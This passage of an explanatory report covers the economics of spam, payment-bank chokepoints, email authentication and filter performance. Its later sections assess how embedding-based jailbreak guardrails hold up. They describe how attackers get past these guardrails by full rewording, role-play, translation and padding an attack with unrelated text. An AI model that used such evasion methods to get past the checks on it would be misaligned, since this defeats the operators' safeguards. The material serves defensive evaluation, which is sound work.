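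Alternatively, the spammer can pay for a disguise that brings the miss rate back up to 10%. That adds $1,229 to income, so the disguise is worth buying only if it costs less than that. The whole botnet was about 67 times as large as the part the researchers observed, which raises the limit to about $82,000, enough to hire a programmer.

But the spammer earns the $82,000 only if the disguise works for all 26 days. If the filter learns to block it after a week, the disguise is worth about $22,000, and after a day about $3,000. So a filter can make evasion unprofitable even if spammers can still evade it, as long as it adapts before they recover the cost of each new disguise. This is why it mattered so much whether filters could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

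If the filter misses 10% of spam, the spammer earns $3.93 per million messages. The campaign therefore loses money whenever sending a million messages costs more than that, even if evasion is free.

### Following the money to the banks

Filters reduce the share of spam that arrives, but a spammer also needs a working website and a way to get paid. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the business that would be hardest to replace.

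Researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010, and used automated browsers to visit sites selling drugs, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. Forty-five affiliate programs were behind these sites. An affiliate program runs the online store, arranges card payments and deliveries, and pays spammers a commission of 30% to 50% for the customers they bring in. The researchers then tried to buy something from each major program. Of 120 attempted purchases, the card network authorised 76, 56 went through, and 49 orders arrived. The researchers used the payment records to identify the banks that received the money.

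| What the business needs | How concentrated it was | What replacing it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | One Russian registrar handled almost 40% of the advertised domains | Under $1 each in bulk |
| Web servers | 100 internet addresses hosted the sites behind over 80% of the spam | Hijacked computers from $5 per thousand, or hosting from $30 a month |
| A bank that accepts card payments | Three banks covered over 95% of the spam | Fees, checks and a delay of days or weeks |

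All three were concentrated, but they differed in how easily spammers could replace them, as the last column shows. If somebody shut down the 100 servers, spammers could rent others the same day. For a new merchant account, a bank and a card network had to agree. Even payment companies that lent out their own accounts took at least five days and held back some of the money in case of problems.

The 95% figure applies only to the three kinds of goods in the study. Levchenko and colleagues made too few purchases to test every site, so they assumed that all the sites in a program used the same bank, which was true of their purchases with two exceptions. Spam used for fraud or to spread malware doesn't need a merchant account, so closing these banks to spammers would not have stopped it.

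### Cutting off servers and payments

In November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a California hosting company, in the best-known attempt to cut off spam at its source. Botnet operators controlled several large botnets from servers there. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost immediately, but returned to around its old level over the following months as operators moved elsewhere and new botnets grew.

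The shutdown imposed a large one-off cost on spammers, who also lost sales for a time. Once sending resumed, each message earned as much as before, so rebuilding was still worthwhile. In the meantime, the shutdown spared people a great deal of spam.

Governments could also take legal action against the sellers. In October 2008 the US Federal Trade Commission persuaded a court in Chicago to freeze the assets of HerbalKing, a group that was reportedly responsible for a third of the world's spam and used the Mega-D botnet. This required a court with power over the people or their money, and often no court had that power when the spammer, the store and the bank were in different countries.

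Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the few foreign banks that served spammers. If a store switched banks, investigators could identify the new one with a test purchase, and they expected to do this faster than the store could open another account. American card issuers had already blocked some payments for online gambling. The plan would have been fairly easy to apply because 85% of test purchases from pharmacies carried the correct drugstore code. If banks had begun blocking the correct codes, stores would have had a reason to use false ones, although the card networks imposed heavy fines for doing so.

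Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for four months after the study. Many programs changed banks in that time, but nearly all moved to another bank on the original list of 13, and only one new bank appeared. The researchers took this as evidence that few banks would accept the business. However, three of the largest programs moved to the new bank at around the same time, so it was possible for programs to find a new one.

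Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing the three banks would not end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. Companies whose products were being counterfeited later tried a similar approach, making test purchases and complaining to the card networks, which pressed banks to close the sellers' accounts. Some programs shut down, while others kept looking for banks.

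Sellers could recover quickly in markets where replacements were cheap. Researchers at ICIR, an internet research centre in Berkeley, bought 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers for about $5,000 and trained software to recognise others made in the same way. Twitter used the software to suspend accounts in bulk. Immediately afterwards, 90% of the new accounts the researchers bought were suspended on arrival. Two weeks later the figure was 50%, and the sellers had not raised their prices.

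### The cost to everyone else

Spammers earned little compared with the harm they did. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American businesses and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the stores they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. The ratio of cost to revenue is therefore about 100 to 1, and it would be higher if the cost estimate were also worldwide. Leaked accounts show that three large pharmacy programs recorded more than $185 million in sales over four years, which suggests that the revenue estimate is at least the right order of magnitude.

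In a working paper of the same title, Reiley and Rao (2012) estimate that spam causes $100 of losses for every dollar of profit a spammer makes, about three times the ratio for car theft. If the $200 million is revenue, the loss per dollar of profit must be more than $100, because spammers spent much of that revenue on goods, card fees and servers.

The ratio shows how wasteful spam was, but it also suggests that defenders had an advantage. Spammers worldwide could not spend more than about $200 million a year in total on evasion without losing money. Email providers and their customers had far more at stake and supported an anti-spam industry worth billions. They could afford to keep improving their filters, while each spammer had only a small income to spend on beating them.

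### Attackers who need only one success

That advantage depends on each success being worth little. Storm needed 12.4 million messages to earn a commission of $49, so even a tiny increase in the cost per message mattered. Infecting computers was already a better use of spam. The postcard campaign gained 3.8 computers per million messages, and renting those out at $3 each would bring in $11 in the first month alone, nearly three times the pharmacy commission for the same number of messages.

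In a hypothetical case, a fraudster emails false $50,000 invoices to company accountants. Filters miss 1% of these emails, and accountants pay one in every thousand they see. Each email is then worth 50 cents on average, more than 100,000 times as much as one of Storm's. The fraudster can afford to research each company, write every email separately and test it against several filters.

In the earlier example, Storm's pharmacy campaign becomes unprofitable when filters miss less than about 0.9% of the messages that mail servers accept. If each false invoice costs one cent to send, nearly 30,000 times as much as a Storm message, the fraud stays profitable until the miss rate falls below 0.02%. An attacker who wants to take over one agent with access to a company's accounts is in much the same position as this fraudster.

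## 2003 to 2026: What kept inboxes usable

Spam grew from about 10% of all email in 1998 to as much as 80% in 2007, but by then most people found it merely annoying because only a small fraction of it reached them. Email providers used several defences at once, and spammers found some answer to each. The defences that lasted either recovered quickly after spammers adapted or relied on evidence that spammers couldn't easily change.

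### Retraining on fresh labels

By 2007, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message from their own mail as spam or good. Ten days of labels made a training set of a million messages, and Hotmail's developers could train a new filter on it in about an hour.

This system was also harder to poison than the "not spam" button, because Hotmail chose which messages the volunteers labelled. A spammer who controlled 1% of the volunteers' accounts would have supplied only about 1% of the labels.

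Spammers responded by changing their messages, sometimes within a week. Filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks older, so the benefit lasted only while retraining continued. Daily labels gave Hotmail a chance to retrain its filters faster than spammers could find new words, though no published figures show who was usually ahead.

The labels also have to come from the mail of people like those the filter will serve. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) built spam filters from GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models. Filters trained on business email classified almost 99% of similar messages correctly, but those trained on a linguistics mailing list got only 70% to 78% of the business email right.

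Providers now use language models to review users' reports. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024), Google's account of that year's changes to Gmail, describes a model trained on spam, phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) and malware. Google says the model reviews 1,000 times as many user reports a day as before and blocks 20% more spam.

### Reputation and sender authentication

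A spammer can keep rewriting a message, but the receiving server always sees the internet address of the computer that delivers it. Several organisations publish blocklists of addresses that have sent spam. In 2007, most lists were updated hourly. Some spammers therefore bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before it was listed, then moved to another. Others rented botnets, which gave them thousands of addresses. Blocklists also caused false positives when an honest sender inherited a spammer's old address or shared one with a spammer.

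A domain name, such as a company's web address, is a better basis for reputation because a business usually keeps its name when it changes servers. But email was designed without any check on the name in the From line. If many people had put a shop's address on their safe lists, a spammer could get past their filters by forging it. Three standards now let a receiving server check the name:

| Standard | What the domain's owner publishes | What the receiving server checks | Main gap |
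|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | A list of servers that may send its mail | Whether the delivering server is on the list | Forwarded mail often fails, and the check covers a return address that readers don't see |
| DKIM | A public key | Whether the message has a valid signature made with the matching private key | The signature may belong to a different domain from the one in the From line |
| DMARC | Instructions for handling mail that fails | Whether the From line matches a domain that passed SPF or DKIM | A spammer can register a new domain and pass |

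When Microsoft released Sender ID, a relative of SPF, in 2004, spammers immediately began exploiting it and used it more than legitimate senders did. They registered new domains, published the right records and passed the check. By 2007, almost 40% of legitimate mail also complied.

Passing the check was therefore no evidence that a message was wanted. Authentication helped because it let providers keep a reliable record of each domain's behaviour. Here is a simple invented formula for a domain that has sent *g* wanted and *b* unwanted messages:

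$$R=\frac{50+g}{100+g+b}$$

A new domain starts with a reputation of 0.5. If its first 1,000 messages are all spam, its reputation falls to 0.05. A shop that has sent 100,000 messages, only 100 of which were unwanted, scores above 0.99. A spammer can't get that score by forging the shop's name.

Spammers can still buy new domains for about a dollar each, so the value of domain reputation depends on how quickly providers update it. If a provider recognises a bad domain after 1,000 messages, domains alone cost the spammer $1,000 per million messages. If it recognises the domain only after 10 million messages, they cost 10 cents per million. By the earlier estimate, Storm's pharmacy spam earned $3.93 per million messages, so it would have lost money in the first case and been profitable in the second.

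### Limits on outgoing mail

Spammers could also send from a large provider's service and benefit from its good reputation. Providers responded by capping how much each account could send, making it harder to open accounts in bulk, and closing accounts that sent spam. Measures that made sending harder worked surprisingly well here, and a provider could introduce them without waiting for the rest of the internet to agree.

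The prices in the earlier sections give a rough idea of how strict the limits must be. On the black market, a Gmail account cost about 10 cents and a Hotmail account about 1 cent. Under the assumptions used for Storm, its pharmacy campaign earned about $165 per million messages that reached an inbox. If every message got through, a spammer would recover the price of a Gmail account after about 600 messages and a Hotmail account after about 60. A daily cap of a few hundred messages is therefore useful only if the provider also closes bad accounts within a day or two.

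Spammers still get around this defence by sending attacks from hijacked accounts. These accounts have a history of normal use, and their owners may not notice the hijacking for some time.

### Puzzles, payments and laws

Some researchers wanted to make bulk email more expensive to send. One method was to require the sender's computer to solve a puzzle for each message, which would take it a few seconds and the recipient's computer almost no time to check. Each computer in the Mega-D botnet could send a message every 0.3 seconds. A ten-second puzzle would have cut the botnet's output from 10 billion messages a day to about 300 million and raised the rental cost from 35 cents to nearly $12 per million messages. Storm's pharmacy campaign would have lost money at that price. But a legitimate newsletter with a million subscribers would have needed 116 days of computing on one machine to send each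 issue, unless its subscribers' email providers exempted it.

The larger obstacle was adoption. Recipients can't refuse mail that lacks a puzzle until most senders attach one, which senders have no reason to do until recipients insist. Microsoft made the first large-scale attempt by including puzzles in Outlook 2007, but they never became a general requirement for sending email.

Micropayment proposals had the same problem. A fee of one-hundredth of a cent per message, or $100 per million, would have been more than enough to stop pharmacy spam. But nearly everyone would have had to join a payment system first, and spammers who sent from hijacked computers might have spent the owners' money.

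Legislation was also disappointing. The US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 allowed unsolicited advertising if it identified the sender accurately and let recipients opt out. Spammers could evade the law by sending from abroad and hiding their identities. Much spam was fraudulent and already illegal, so another law did little to deter it.

### The 2024 rules for bulk senders

The largest mailbox providers could solve the adoption problem because few businesses would risk losing access to their users. In 2023, Google announced rules for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*). From February 2024, these senders had to authenticate their mail, let people unsubscribe from advertising with one click, and honour those requests within two days, rather than the ten business days CAN-SPAM allows. Yahoo joined Google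 in introducing the requirements.

Senders also have to keep the share of their mail that recipients report as spam below a limit. The limit was still 0.3% in December 2026, according to *Mailgun Adds Alerts at Google's 0.3% Spam Rate Limit* (Touil, 2026). For a sender of 5,000 messages, that is 15 reports. The rule doesn't depend on a message's wording, so rewording helps a bulk sender stay below the limit only if it leads fewer recipients to report the message.

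Google introduced the rules gradually. HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection* describes an initial period of temporary rejections, in which senders could fix their systems. Google's error messages are unusually informative. One code listed in Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* means that Gmail has slowed the sender's mail because it failed SPF. A content filter that explained its decisions this way would help spammers evade it. But a sender can fix an SPF failure only by identifying the domain responsible for the mail, which is what Google wants.

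The published results mostly concern authentication. Google began requiring some form of it in 2022, and Kumaran says Gmail users then received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats Google's figures for 2024, a further 65% reduction and 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages. If both figures describe the same traffic, about 143 billion such messages remained. Valimail sells authentication services, and both companies had reason to present the rules as a success.

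None of these figures measures how much spam disappeared. Some of the missing mail was probably forged, but some senders must have set up authentication, which spammers can do too.

Stricter filtering may be hurting legitimate senders. Alaa reports in *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says* that the share of tracked mail reaching Gmail inboxes fell from 91% to 82% between the first and third quarters of 2026. The figure comes from Validity, which helps businesses get their advertising delivered. It doesn't separate advertising people wanted from advertising they didn't, so it isn't a false positive rate.

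Verifying a sender's identity can even replace content filtering. Google began exempting verified political campaigns from Gmail's spam filter in August 2026, Campbell (2026) reported in *Gmail verification program lets political campaigns escape its spam filter*. The exemption prevents false positives for those senders, but recipients who don't want the mail lose the filter's protection.

### Text classifiers still fail under attack

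Providers have also improved how their filters process text. Google (2023) described RETVec, which turns words into lists of numbers for Gmail's spam classifier. Its developers trained it on deliberately misspelled text so that a word and its disguised forms get similar lists. This makes look-alike letters and invisible characters less effective for evading the filter.

By Google's own measurements, RETVec improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38% and reduced the false positive rate by 19.4%. The first number can't refer to Gmail's entire defence, which Google says was already blocking more than 99.9% of spam. Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* adds that missed spam fell by nearly 18%. If both changes come from the same test, simple algebra gives the classifier's recall. Let *r* be its recall before the change:

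$$1-1.38r=0.82(1-r)\quad\Rightarrow\quad r\approx0.32$$

The classifier's recall would then have risen from about 32% to about 44%. Google may have tested it on especially difficult messages or at a very strict threshold. Even so, the result suggests that Gmail's high overall recall depends on much more than this classifier.

Recent experiments have found that text classifiers are still easy to mislead. Tang and Li inserted words or sentences typical of legitimate mail into spam. Their fully trained filters, which normally missed 1% to 3% of spam, missed all of the altered spam when the added text came first, 33% to 52% when it followed the first sentence, and 2% to 10% when it came at the end.

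Tang and Li's filters read only the first 32 tokens of each message, or about two dozen ordinary words. Text added at the start took up most or all of that space, so the filters read little of the actual spam. In longer messages, they never read text added at the end. This limit is a simpler explanation for much of the effect than Tang and Li's suggestion that early text influences how a language model interprets what follows. A filter that reads the entire message should have a miss rate below the 100% found here.

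Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, tested six neural networks on old business email. They chose which words to change by measuring how strongly one of the filters associated each word with spam.

| Change to the messages | Accuracy of the six filters |
|---|---|
| None | 97% to 99% |
| Chosen words swapped for synonyms | 94% to 97% |
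| Chosen words deleted | 65% to 86% |
| Chosen words replaced with a marker for unknown words | 55% to 89% |
| Entirely new messages written by GPT-3.5 | 32% to 71% |

About half of the test messages were spam, so an accuracy of 55% is hardly better than guessing. Replacing words with synonyms did little damage, partly because many of the chosen words had no synonyms. The more destructive changes are less realistic. Hotoğlu and colleagues also altered legitimate messages, which a spammer can't do, and a spam message may no longer work as an advertisement without its most important words.

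The age of the training data, rather than AI authorship, may explain much of the result in the last row. The filters had learned from email that was about two decades old, and they misclassified many of the legitimate messages that GPT-3.5 wrote as well as the spam. Tang and Li's filters also did badly on unfamiliar mail that no AI had written.

### Adding up several signals

Inboxes can stay usable even when a text classifier fails these tests, because a provider's filter combines the text with other evidence. In this invented example, the filter adds up scores as a naive Bayes filter does, with positive numbers as evidence of spam, and blocks a message if the total is at least 3. That threshold corresponds to a spam probability of about 95% if spam and legitimate mail are equally common.

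| Evidence | Ordinary spam | Reworded spam | Reworded spam from a hijacked business account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | +4 | −1 | −1 |
| Sender's reputation | +2 | +2 | −3 |
| Reputation of the linked website | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Number of similar messages | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Total | +10 | +4 | −4 |

A spammer can reword a message to make it look innocent, but the filter still blocks it because the sender and the website have bad records. To get it through, the spammer also has to replace the sender and the website, and good replacements cost more than new words. This is why replacing words with synonyms, as Karlberger and colleagues did, had little effect on SpamAssassin.

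Signs that a message is legitimate can also outweigh signs that it is malicious, as in a good-word attack. In the last column, the hijacked account's good reputation outweighs everything else. Providers can limit this by letting some evidence, such as a link to a known phishing site, block a message regardless of other signals. According to Google, Gmail began using a second model in late 2024 that examines hundreds of signals when another part of the system flags a message as risky, then determines how Gmail handles it.

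### Current filter performance

Kumaran wrote that Gmail blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day in 2023. If that was 99.9% of the total, about 15 million a day got through. Spread across the 2.5 billion users Google reported a year later, that is one message per person every five or six months. The real average may be quite different, since Google doesn't explain how it counts the spam it misses. If it relies on users' reports, its count leaves out any spam nobody reported.

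The same doubt applies to Google's statement that users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Better filtering would reduce reports, but so would more convincing scams.

Independent tests broadly support the high figures. In May 2026, Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, sent 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 legitimate ones through filters from several companies, in real time:

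| Filter | Spam caught | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Eight commercial products | 99.90% to 99.99% | None |
| Zoho Mail | 99.39% | None |
| Rspamd Premium | 92.96% | 2 |
| Rspamd, open source | 68.01% | 39 |

A product that made no errors in 1,177 messages could still have a false positive rate as high as 0.25%. About half of the participating products were tested privately and their results are unpublished, so the table may leave out some poor performers. Most of the spam came from Project Honey Pot, a network of trap addresses. Traps are good at collecting mass mailings but rarely receive fraud written for one company.

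Results can also change quickly. Coro's product caught only 92.8% of spam in the March 2026 test, reported in Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2026), and 99.9% in the May test. Rspamd's catch rate fell from 91% in Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025) to 68% a year later. Răileanu and Luca don't explain the drop, but it shows that having a spam filter doesn't guarantee a high catch rate.

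### Spam written by language models

AI probably wrote much of the spam in these tests. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated that language models wrote at least 51% of spam by April 2025 (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*). The figure was about 14% for emails that impersonate a colleague or supplier to steal money. The researchers used programs that recognise AI-written text, and checked how often these made mistakes on emails from before ChatGPT's release, which were almost certainly written by people.

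Attackers used the models to polish their language and write several versions of the same message. The variation makes spam harder to catch with filters that match copies, and good grammar removes a clue that readers once relied on. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, was still not worried as long as AI-generated spam remained text.

The study can't show whether AI helps spam get past filters because it covered only malicious emails that Barracuda had detected. The test results are more useful, though they don't separate AI-written spam from the rest. NoSpamProxy, for example, caught 99.96% of spam in June 2025 and 99.99% a year later. If AI-written text, which makes up half of all spam, had defeated the best filters, their catch rates should have dropped noticeably.

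That conclusion applies to mass mailings. Proofpoint, another security company, argues that AI is removing the behavioural clues that reveal more targeted fraud (The Hacker News, *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports*, 2026). Proofpoint has an interest in this argument because it sells a filter meant to judge a message's intent. Mail filters have also begun to check for attacks on AI agents. Microsoft's filters caught almost 10,000 prompt injections in four weeks, according to Touil's *Microsoft: 10,000 Email Prompt Injections in Four Weeks* (2026).

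### Attacks that borrow a good reputation

The difficult messages in the 2026 tests came from senders that filters had reason to trust. Răileanu and Luca describe a phishing message that an attacker sent through Jira, a widely used system for handling customer requests. The message carried a valid signature from Atlassian, which runs Jira. Another came from a Microsoft 365 account that someone had probably hijacked. It passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and Microsoft's filter rated it as unlikely to be spam. Its text was short and businesslike, and the harmful link was inside an attached document.

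In the September 2026 round, Răileanu and Luca found a fake payment reminder from a properly authenticated domain. Its link led to a page that checked each visitor's browser before redirecting them to the suspicious site, so a security program that followed the link might have detected nothing wrong. Nearly every signal in the invented table would have looked harmless.

Such attacks are hard to stop with sender reputation, because a provider can't treat all mail from Atlassian or Microsoft as suspicious without blocking a lot of legitimate business mail. The provider has to judge the individual account, wait for the company that hosts the account to close it, or fall back on checking the message's text and link.

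## 2023 to 2026: Similarity guardrails tested on reworded and padded text

A similarity guardrail checks only the text, usually without a record of the sender's past behaviour, so its value depends on whether an embedding still matches an attack after someone has reworded or padded it. Most tests have used attacks written in advance, so they measure a single attempt. An attacker who can adapt and try again should succeed more often.

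### Five embedding models and the same 250 texts

API7 ran the most detailed test of rewording, on 1 September 2026. It wrote a blocklist of only four entries for each of five policies, covering weapons, illegal drugs, jailbreaks (attempts to make a model drop its safety rules), personal data and mentions of competitors. It then used five embedding models from four companies to score 250 texts, half in English and half in Chinese, against the lists.

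The English half contained 75 attacks, 40 harmless requests and 10 exact copies of listed examples as a check. The attacks came in five groups of 15, ranging from near paraphrases of a listed example to attempts at the same goal in unrelated words. Twenty-five of the harmless requests were on a topic related to one of the policies. For each embedding model, API7 chose the lowest threshold that blocked at most two (5%) of the 40 harmless requests.

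| Embedding model | Threshold | Near paraphrase | Same intent, rewritten | Role-play | Indirect approach | Unrelated words | All 75 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.47 | 100% | 53% | 27% | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.43 | 100% | 67% | 40% | 67% | 40% | 63% |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.67 | 100% | 93% | 87% | 93% | 73% | 89% |
| qwen3-embedding-8b | 0.63 | 100% | 73% | 40% | 60% | 20% | 59% |
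| bge-m3 | 0.61 | 100% | 67% | 40% | 27% | 13% | 49% |

Every model in API7's test caught every near paraphrase. Embeddings handled light rewording clearly better than the spam filters had, since synonyms had got a lot of spam past DSPAM.

Rewriting the whole request was much more effective. With four of the five models, the guardrail caught only 13% to 40% of attacks that pursued the same goal in unrelated words. Role-play was almost as effective against those four.

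Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks, but it would also block harmless requests, because the two had similar scores:

| Embedding model | Highest score, unrelated harmless request | Highest score, related harmless request | Median attack | Attacks scoring no higher than the top harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.228 | 0.498 | 0.448 | 56% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.198 | 0.462 | 0.487 | 44% |
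| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.542 | 0.676 | 0.731 | 12% |
| qwen3-embedding-8b | 0.459 | 0.657 | 0.664 | 49% |
| bge-m3 | 0.480 | 0.629 | 0.600 | 57% |

With the same four models, a threshold high enough to let all 40 harmless requests through would catch only 43% to 56% of the attacks. Google's model did much better, even though it gave unrelated texts the highest scores of any model. A filter can therefore work well even if unrelated texts score high, as long as attacks score higher.

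All five thresholds were well above the scores of the unrelated requests, so any false positives came from the 25 requests on related topics. Two false positives among those 25 would be a rate of 8%. A gateway whose users seldom discuss weapons or drugs should have a lower rate than in the test, while a pharmacy's might have a higher one.

The percentages are rough because each group had only 15 attacks. Catching 3 of 15 is compatible with a true recall from 4% to 48%, and catching all 15 is compatible with a true recall as low as 78%. API7 also set the thresholds on the same harmless requests it used to count false positives. Its list had only four entries, and a longer one would probably catch more attacks.

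Still, API7 sells the gateway and had no obvious reason to make it look worse than it is. It tells customers not to rely on a semantic guardrail alone for an important policy and recommends adding keyword rules and a dedicated injection detector.

### A list of 13,811 attacks

A longer list might make up for the weakness against rewriting. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, used 13,811 unsafe English prompts from a public collection. They removed duplicates and fragments, and kept a prompt only if at least one of two other safety models also flagged it. Their filter used the same blocking rule as the commercial products.

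They tested it on four collections and chose thresholds that kept the false positive rate at about 1% or less. These are the results for English:

| Test collection | Recall with BGE-M3 | Recall with multilingual-e5-large | Recall with jina-embeddings-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the same source as the list | 25.6% | 24.4% | 12.4% |
| Injections that mostly follow standard templates | 91.9% | 95.2% | 93.8% |
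| JailbreakBench, 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests | 23.0% | 15.0% | 19.0% |
| Aegis 2.0, a varied collection of unsafe content | 3.3% | 3.9% | 3.8% |

The results depended far more on the test collection than on the embedding model. Judged by the second row alone, the problem looks almost solved. Similarly, the Nilsimsa digest produced no false positives on one collection of email and far too many on another.

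The last row exaggerates the effect of rewording, because Aegis covers many kinds of unsafe content that a list of jailbreaks was unlikely to include. The first row is more worrying, because the filter caught only a quarter of the test prompts even though they came from the same source as the list. The harmless prompts in that collection also resembled the listed ones, so the threshold had to be high to keep false positives down.

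Alanova and colleagues also passed the prompts to three language models, with and without the filter. The filter reduced successful jailbreaks by an average of 96% on the first collection and by 50%, 44% and 19% on the other three. Their counts imply that it let through only 4 to 14 of 500 translated attacks from the first collection, a recall of at least 97%. But at a false positive rate of about 1%, its recall on those translations was only 20% to 23%. So the 96% reduction must have come from a much lower threshold, at which the filter would also have blocked a large share of harmless prompts.

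### What a longer list costs

The list-size formula from the early spam filters predicts that false positives rise as a blocklist grows. Alanova and colleagues tested this by comparing a quarter of their list with the whole of it. In the last column of this table, the formula has been applied to the false positive rate of the quarter list, on the assumption that entries match harmless prompts independently:

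| Test collection (English) | Recall, quarter list | Recall, full list | False positives, quarter list | False positives, full list | Formula's prediction for full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the list | 94.8% | 98.1% | 63.2% | 80.1% | 98.2% |
| Standard templates | 82.4% | 94.0% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 62.0% | 80.0% | 28.0% | 55.0% | 73.1% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 16.9% | 28.8% | 5.5% | 11.8% | 20.3% |

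False positives rose on all four collections, but by less than the formula predicts, presumably because many of the added entries resembled existing ones and matched the same harmless prompts. Operators tend to add attacks that the existing list missed. These overlap less with the old entries, so false positives might grow faster in practice than they did here.

The value of the full list depended on the attacks. On the first collection, it gained three percentage points of recall but blocked another 17% of harmless prompts. On the templated attacks, it caught 91.9%, about nine percentage points more than the quarter list had, even after a higher threshold brought false positives back down to 1%.

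Alanova and colleagues don't state which threshold they used for this comparison. The results for templated attacks fit a threshold of 0.66, which they propose for every language to keep false positives near 1%. If they used 0.66, it blocked four out of five harmless prompts in the first collection.

### Templates and automatic rewriting

Other researchers have also found that similarity checks work best on attacks that reuse a template. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak filter whose first stage compares each prompt with a list of stored attacks. In one experiment, the list started empty, and the filter added attacks that a later check caught. The filter soon caught nearly all attacks that used a fixed template, because the differences between versions barely changed their meaning. It did much worse against two methods in which a second language model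 repeatedly rewrites each prompt.

This resembles what happened at Hotmail, where a trick with many forms outlasted a trick with only one. A template counts as one form no matter how many people copy it. With embeddings, texts that have nearly the same meaning also count as one form, but an attacker can still switch to a different approach.

Chang and colleagues then attacked the list itself by having a language model replace words with synonyms to make each prompt less similar to the stored attacks. More prompts got past the list, but the filter as a whole detected a larger share of incoming prompts. Its second stage, in which a language model compares the prompt with written summaries of known attack methods, more than made up for the loss. Some spammers' disguises had similarly made their messages easier to detect.

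The second stage is slow, however. Checking a prompt took 6.8 seconds on average, most of it spent waiting for an outside language model. The complete filter blocked 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, and Chang and colleagues attribute most of those mistakes to similarity matching.

### Attacks in another language

Translation changes every word of an attack but leaves its meaning almost intact, so it should be an easy case for embeddings. API7's results depended on the model:

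| Embedding model | Median attack score: English list, English attacks | English list, Chinese attacks | Chinese list, Chinese attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| qwen3-embedding-8b | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| bge-m3 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

With text-embedding-3-large, the median Chinese attack scored 0.38 against an English list, below that model's threshold of 0.43, so at least half of the Chinese attacks would have got through. A Chinese list restored most of the lost similarity. With bge-m3, the English list worked about as well on Chinese attacks as on English ones.

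Alanova and colleagues translated their test prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, using Google Translate and an open translation model. With BGE-M3 and a separate threshold for each language, recall on the templated attacks fell from 91.9% to between 78.5% and 87.7%. Other embedding models sometimes did much worse. On the first collection, multilingual-e5-large caught 24.4% of the English attacks but only 4.8% of those the open model translated into Chinese.

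An operator can deal with this language gap more easily than with rewriting, because a service usually covers a limited number of languages. But someone has to notice the gap, because AISIX doesn't detect a request's language or warn the operator when it differs from the list's.

### How unrelated text dilutes a match

Innocent text around an attack can weaken a similarity guardrail in much the same way that good-word attacks weakened spam filters. This can happen by accident, for instance when an injection sits in a long web page.

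Suppose that a text has two unrelated parts whose embeddings are at right angles, and that the embedding of the whole text is their average, weighted by length. If one part is an exact copy of a blocklist entry and makes up a share *w* of the text, the whole text's similarity to that entry is

$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2}}$$

| Share of the text that matches the entry exactly | Similarity of the whole text to the entry |
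|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 35% | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.32 |
| 10% | 0.11 |

At a threshold of 0.47, the guardrail would miss a listed attack that made up a quarter of the text, even with its wording unchanged. Unrelated texts often have a slightly positive similarity, which would raise the score a little. If the attack and the rest of the text had a similarity of 0.1, the whole text would score 0.40, still below the threshold.

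This is why API7's gateway screens each message in a conversation separately. But that only helps when the unrelated text is in another message. A fetched web page may be a single long message, and AISIX scores each model reply as one text. WSO2 checks the entire request by default, which leaves even more room for dilution.

Cutting long texts into passages would help, as short samples helped Nilsimsa, but it would also give each text more chances to match the list by accident. If each passage had a 1% chance of a false match and the matches were independent, a harmless page of 20 passages would have an 18% chance of being blocked.

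### How real embedding models treat long texts

A text's embedding is, to a good first approximation, the average of its parts' embeddings, even though the model processes the text as a whole. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) approximated the embeddings of longer texts with weighted sums of their sentences' embeddings. With the best weights, the sums accounted for an average of 88% of the variation in the original embeddings.

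Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, proved how averaging affects a text of *k* sentences, each with an embedding of length 1. If *D* is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between two of the sentences, the average similarity between a sentence and the whole text is

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{k-1}{k}D}$$

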